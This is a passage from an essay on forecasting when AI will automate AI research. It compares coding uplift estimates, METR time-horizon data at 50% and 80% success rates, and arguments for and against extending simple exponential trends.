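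In 2026 they added two other measures, the leading company's revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers. They give uplift the most weight. In a simplified version of the calculation, the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20. The time remaining is then

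5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

Uplift largely avoids the problem of converting a test score into useful work, but it is much harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, but people probably overestimate how much their tools help them. METR's experiments suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers left out the tasks that AI would have sped up most. In the same formula, a current uplift of 4 gives 13 months and 1.2 gives 33 months.

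Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date. The agreement is some reassurance, but the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed what they already believed.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came closer to observing the target. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, so the conclusion still depends partly on easier variants. METR also warns that much of the evidence it had to redact could support several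 interpretations.

### Converting a score with paired comparisons

A forecaster can also estimate g from a paired comparison and add the resulting delay to the trend. This requires less guesswork than a list of gaps, but g has to be fairly stable. In METR's study of patches, the automated horizon was 2 times the maintainers' horizon for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9 for Opus 4, 20 for GPT-5 and 6 for Sonnet 4.5. At a four-month doubling time, those ratios imply delays of 4 to 17 months.

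The ratio may also be wrong for longer tasks. Because human time predicts difficulty so poorly for the shortest tasks, Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All five of the maintainers' horizons fall between 2 and 8 minutes. If automated grading overstates the ability of today's models by the same amount, g is probably smaller at horizons of several hours, and so is the delay.

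We have more data on the effect of requiring a higher success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the task lengths at which recent models succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 4.3 |
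| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The 50% horizon is typically about 6 times the 80% horizon, so if horizons double every four months, models reach a given threshold about 10 months later under the 80% standard. The choice of standard also affects which releases look like breakthroughs. Opus 4.6 caused excitement because its 50% horizon was nearly two and a half times Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon was only 1.4 times as long, and shorter than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The confidence intervals are wide enough that some of these differences could be noise.

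Which success rate matters depends on the danger. A criminal who can attack a thousand companies may need to succeed only once, so even the 50% horizon could be too strict. An AI that runs a research project unsupervised has to be right far more often than 80% of the time.

The kind of task can matter more than the grader or the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes a forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The same forecast puts the 90% horizon at hours or days. Tasks that call for judgment are at the other extreme. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

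A conversion rate from one of these areas therefore can't be applied to another. Automated and human grading of code might give a usable rate for forecasting AI research, since much of that research is programming. One small trial can't provide a usable rate for biology.

### The case for simple trends

Still, there are good reasons to keep extending simple trends. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged and causes only a limited delay. METR has argued that its long-run forecast would hold despite a tenfold error in the horizons. By the delay formula, a tenfold overestimate means a delay of 23 months at a seven-month doubling time, which hardly matters to someone asking whether AI will do month-long projects within a decade.

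There is fairly good evidence that the trend is robust. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time. METR has found similar exponential growth in other areas of work, though the horizons start from very different levels. It also reports that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity.

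Forecasts based on simple trends are also quick to update and easy to prove wrong. Cotra could see within a month that the January forecast was too low. A forecaster who estimates seven gaps separately can more easily adjust one of them and keep the same conclusion. In mathematics, the people who trusted the recent trend did better than those who expected a large gap between test problems and real ones.

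In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the main assumption of this defence, that the errors affect all tasks equally. By Witkin's count, about a third of the task families that could be matched to METR's main collection have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Witkin also argues that the human times may be overstated much more for long tasks than for short ones, because METR's hired engineers were new to the tasks and paid partly by the hour. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a related bias that can't be tested with the published data.

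To see how much an uneven error could matter, suppose that METR is right about how long 5-minute tasks take, but that its 5-hour tasks would take someone with the right expertise only one hour. Progress measured as 5.9 doublings, from 5 minutes to 5 hours, would really be only 3.6 doublings, from 5 minutes to one hour. A measured doubling time of four months would really be 6.6 months, and the forecast's error would grow with each doubling.

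Witkin's objection limits what the trend is good for, but it doesn't justify the conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph and should abandon it. Even in the invented example, the horizon grows twelvefold, and no flaw in METR's timing could explain models' success on problems they have since solved. Someone asking whether dangerous capabilities will arrive within ten years can use the trend with little correction. But a company deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards has a margin of months, so it needs to know how its tests differ from the real task.
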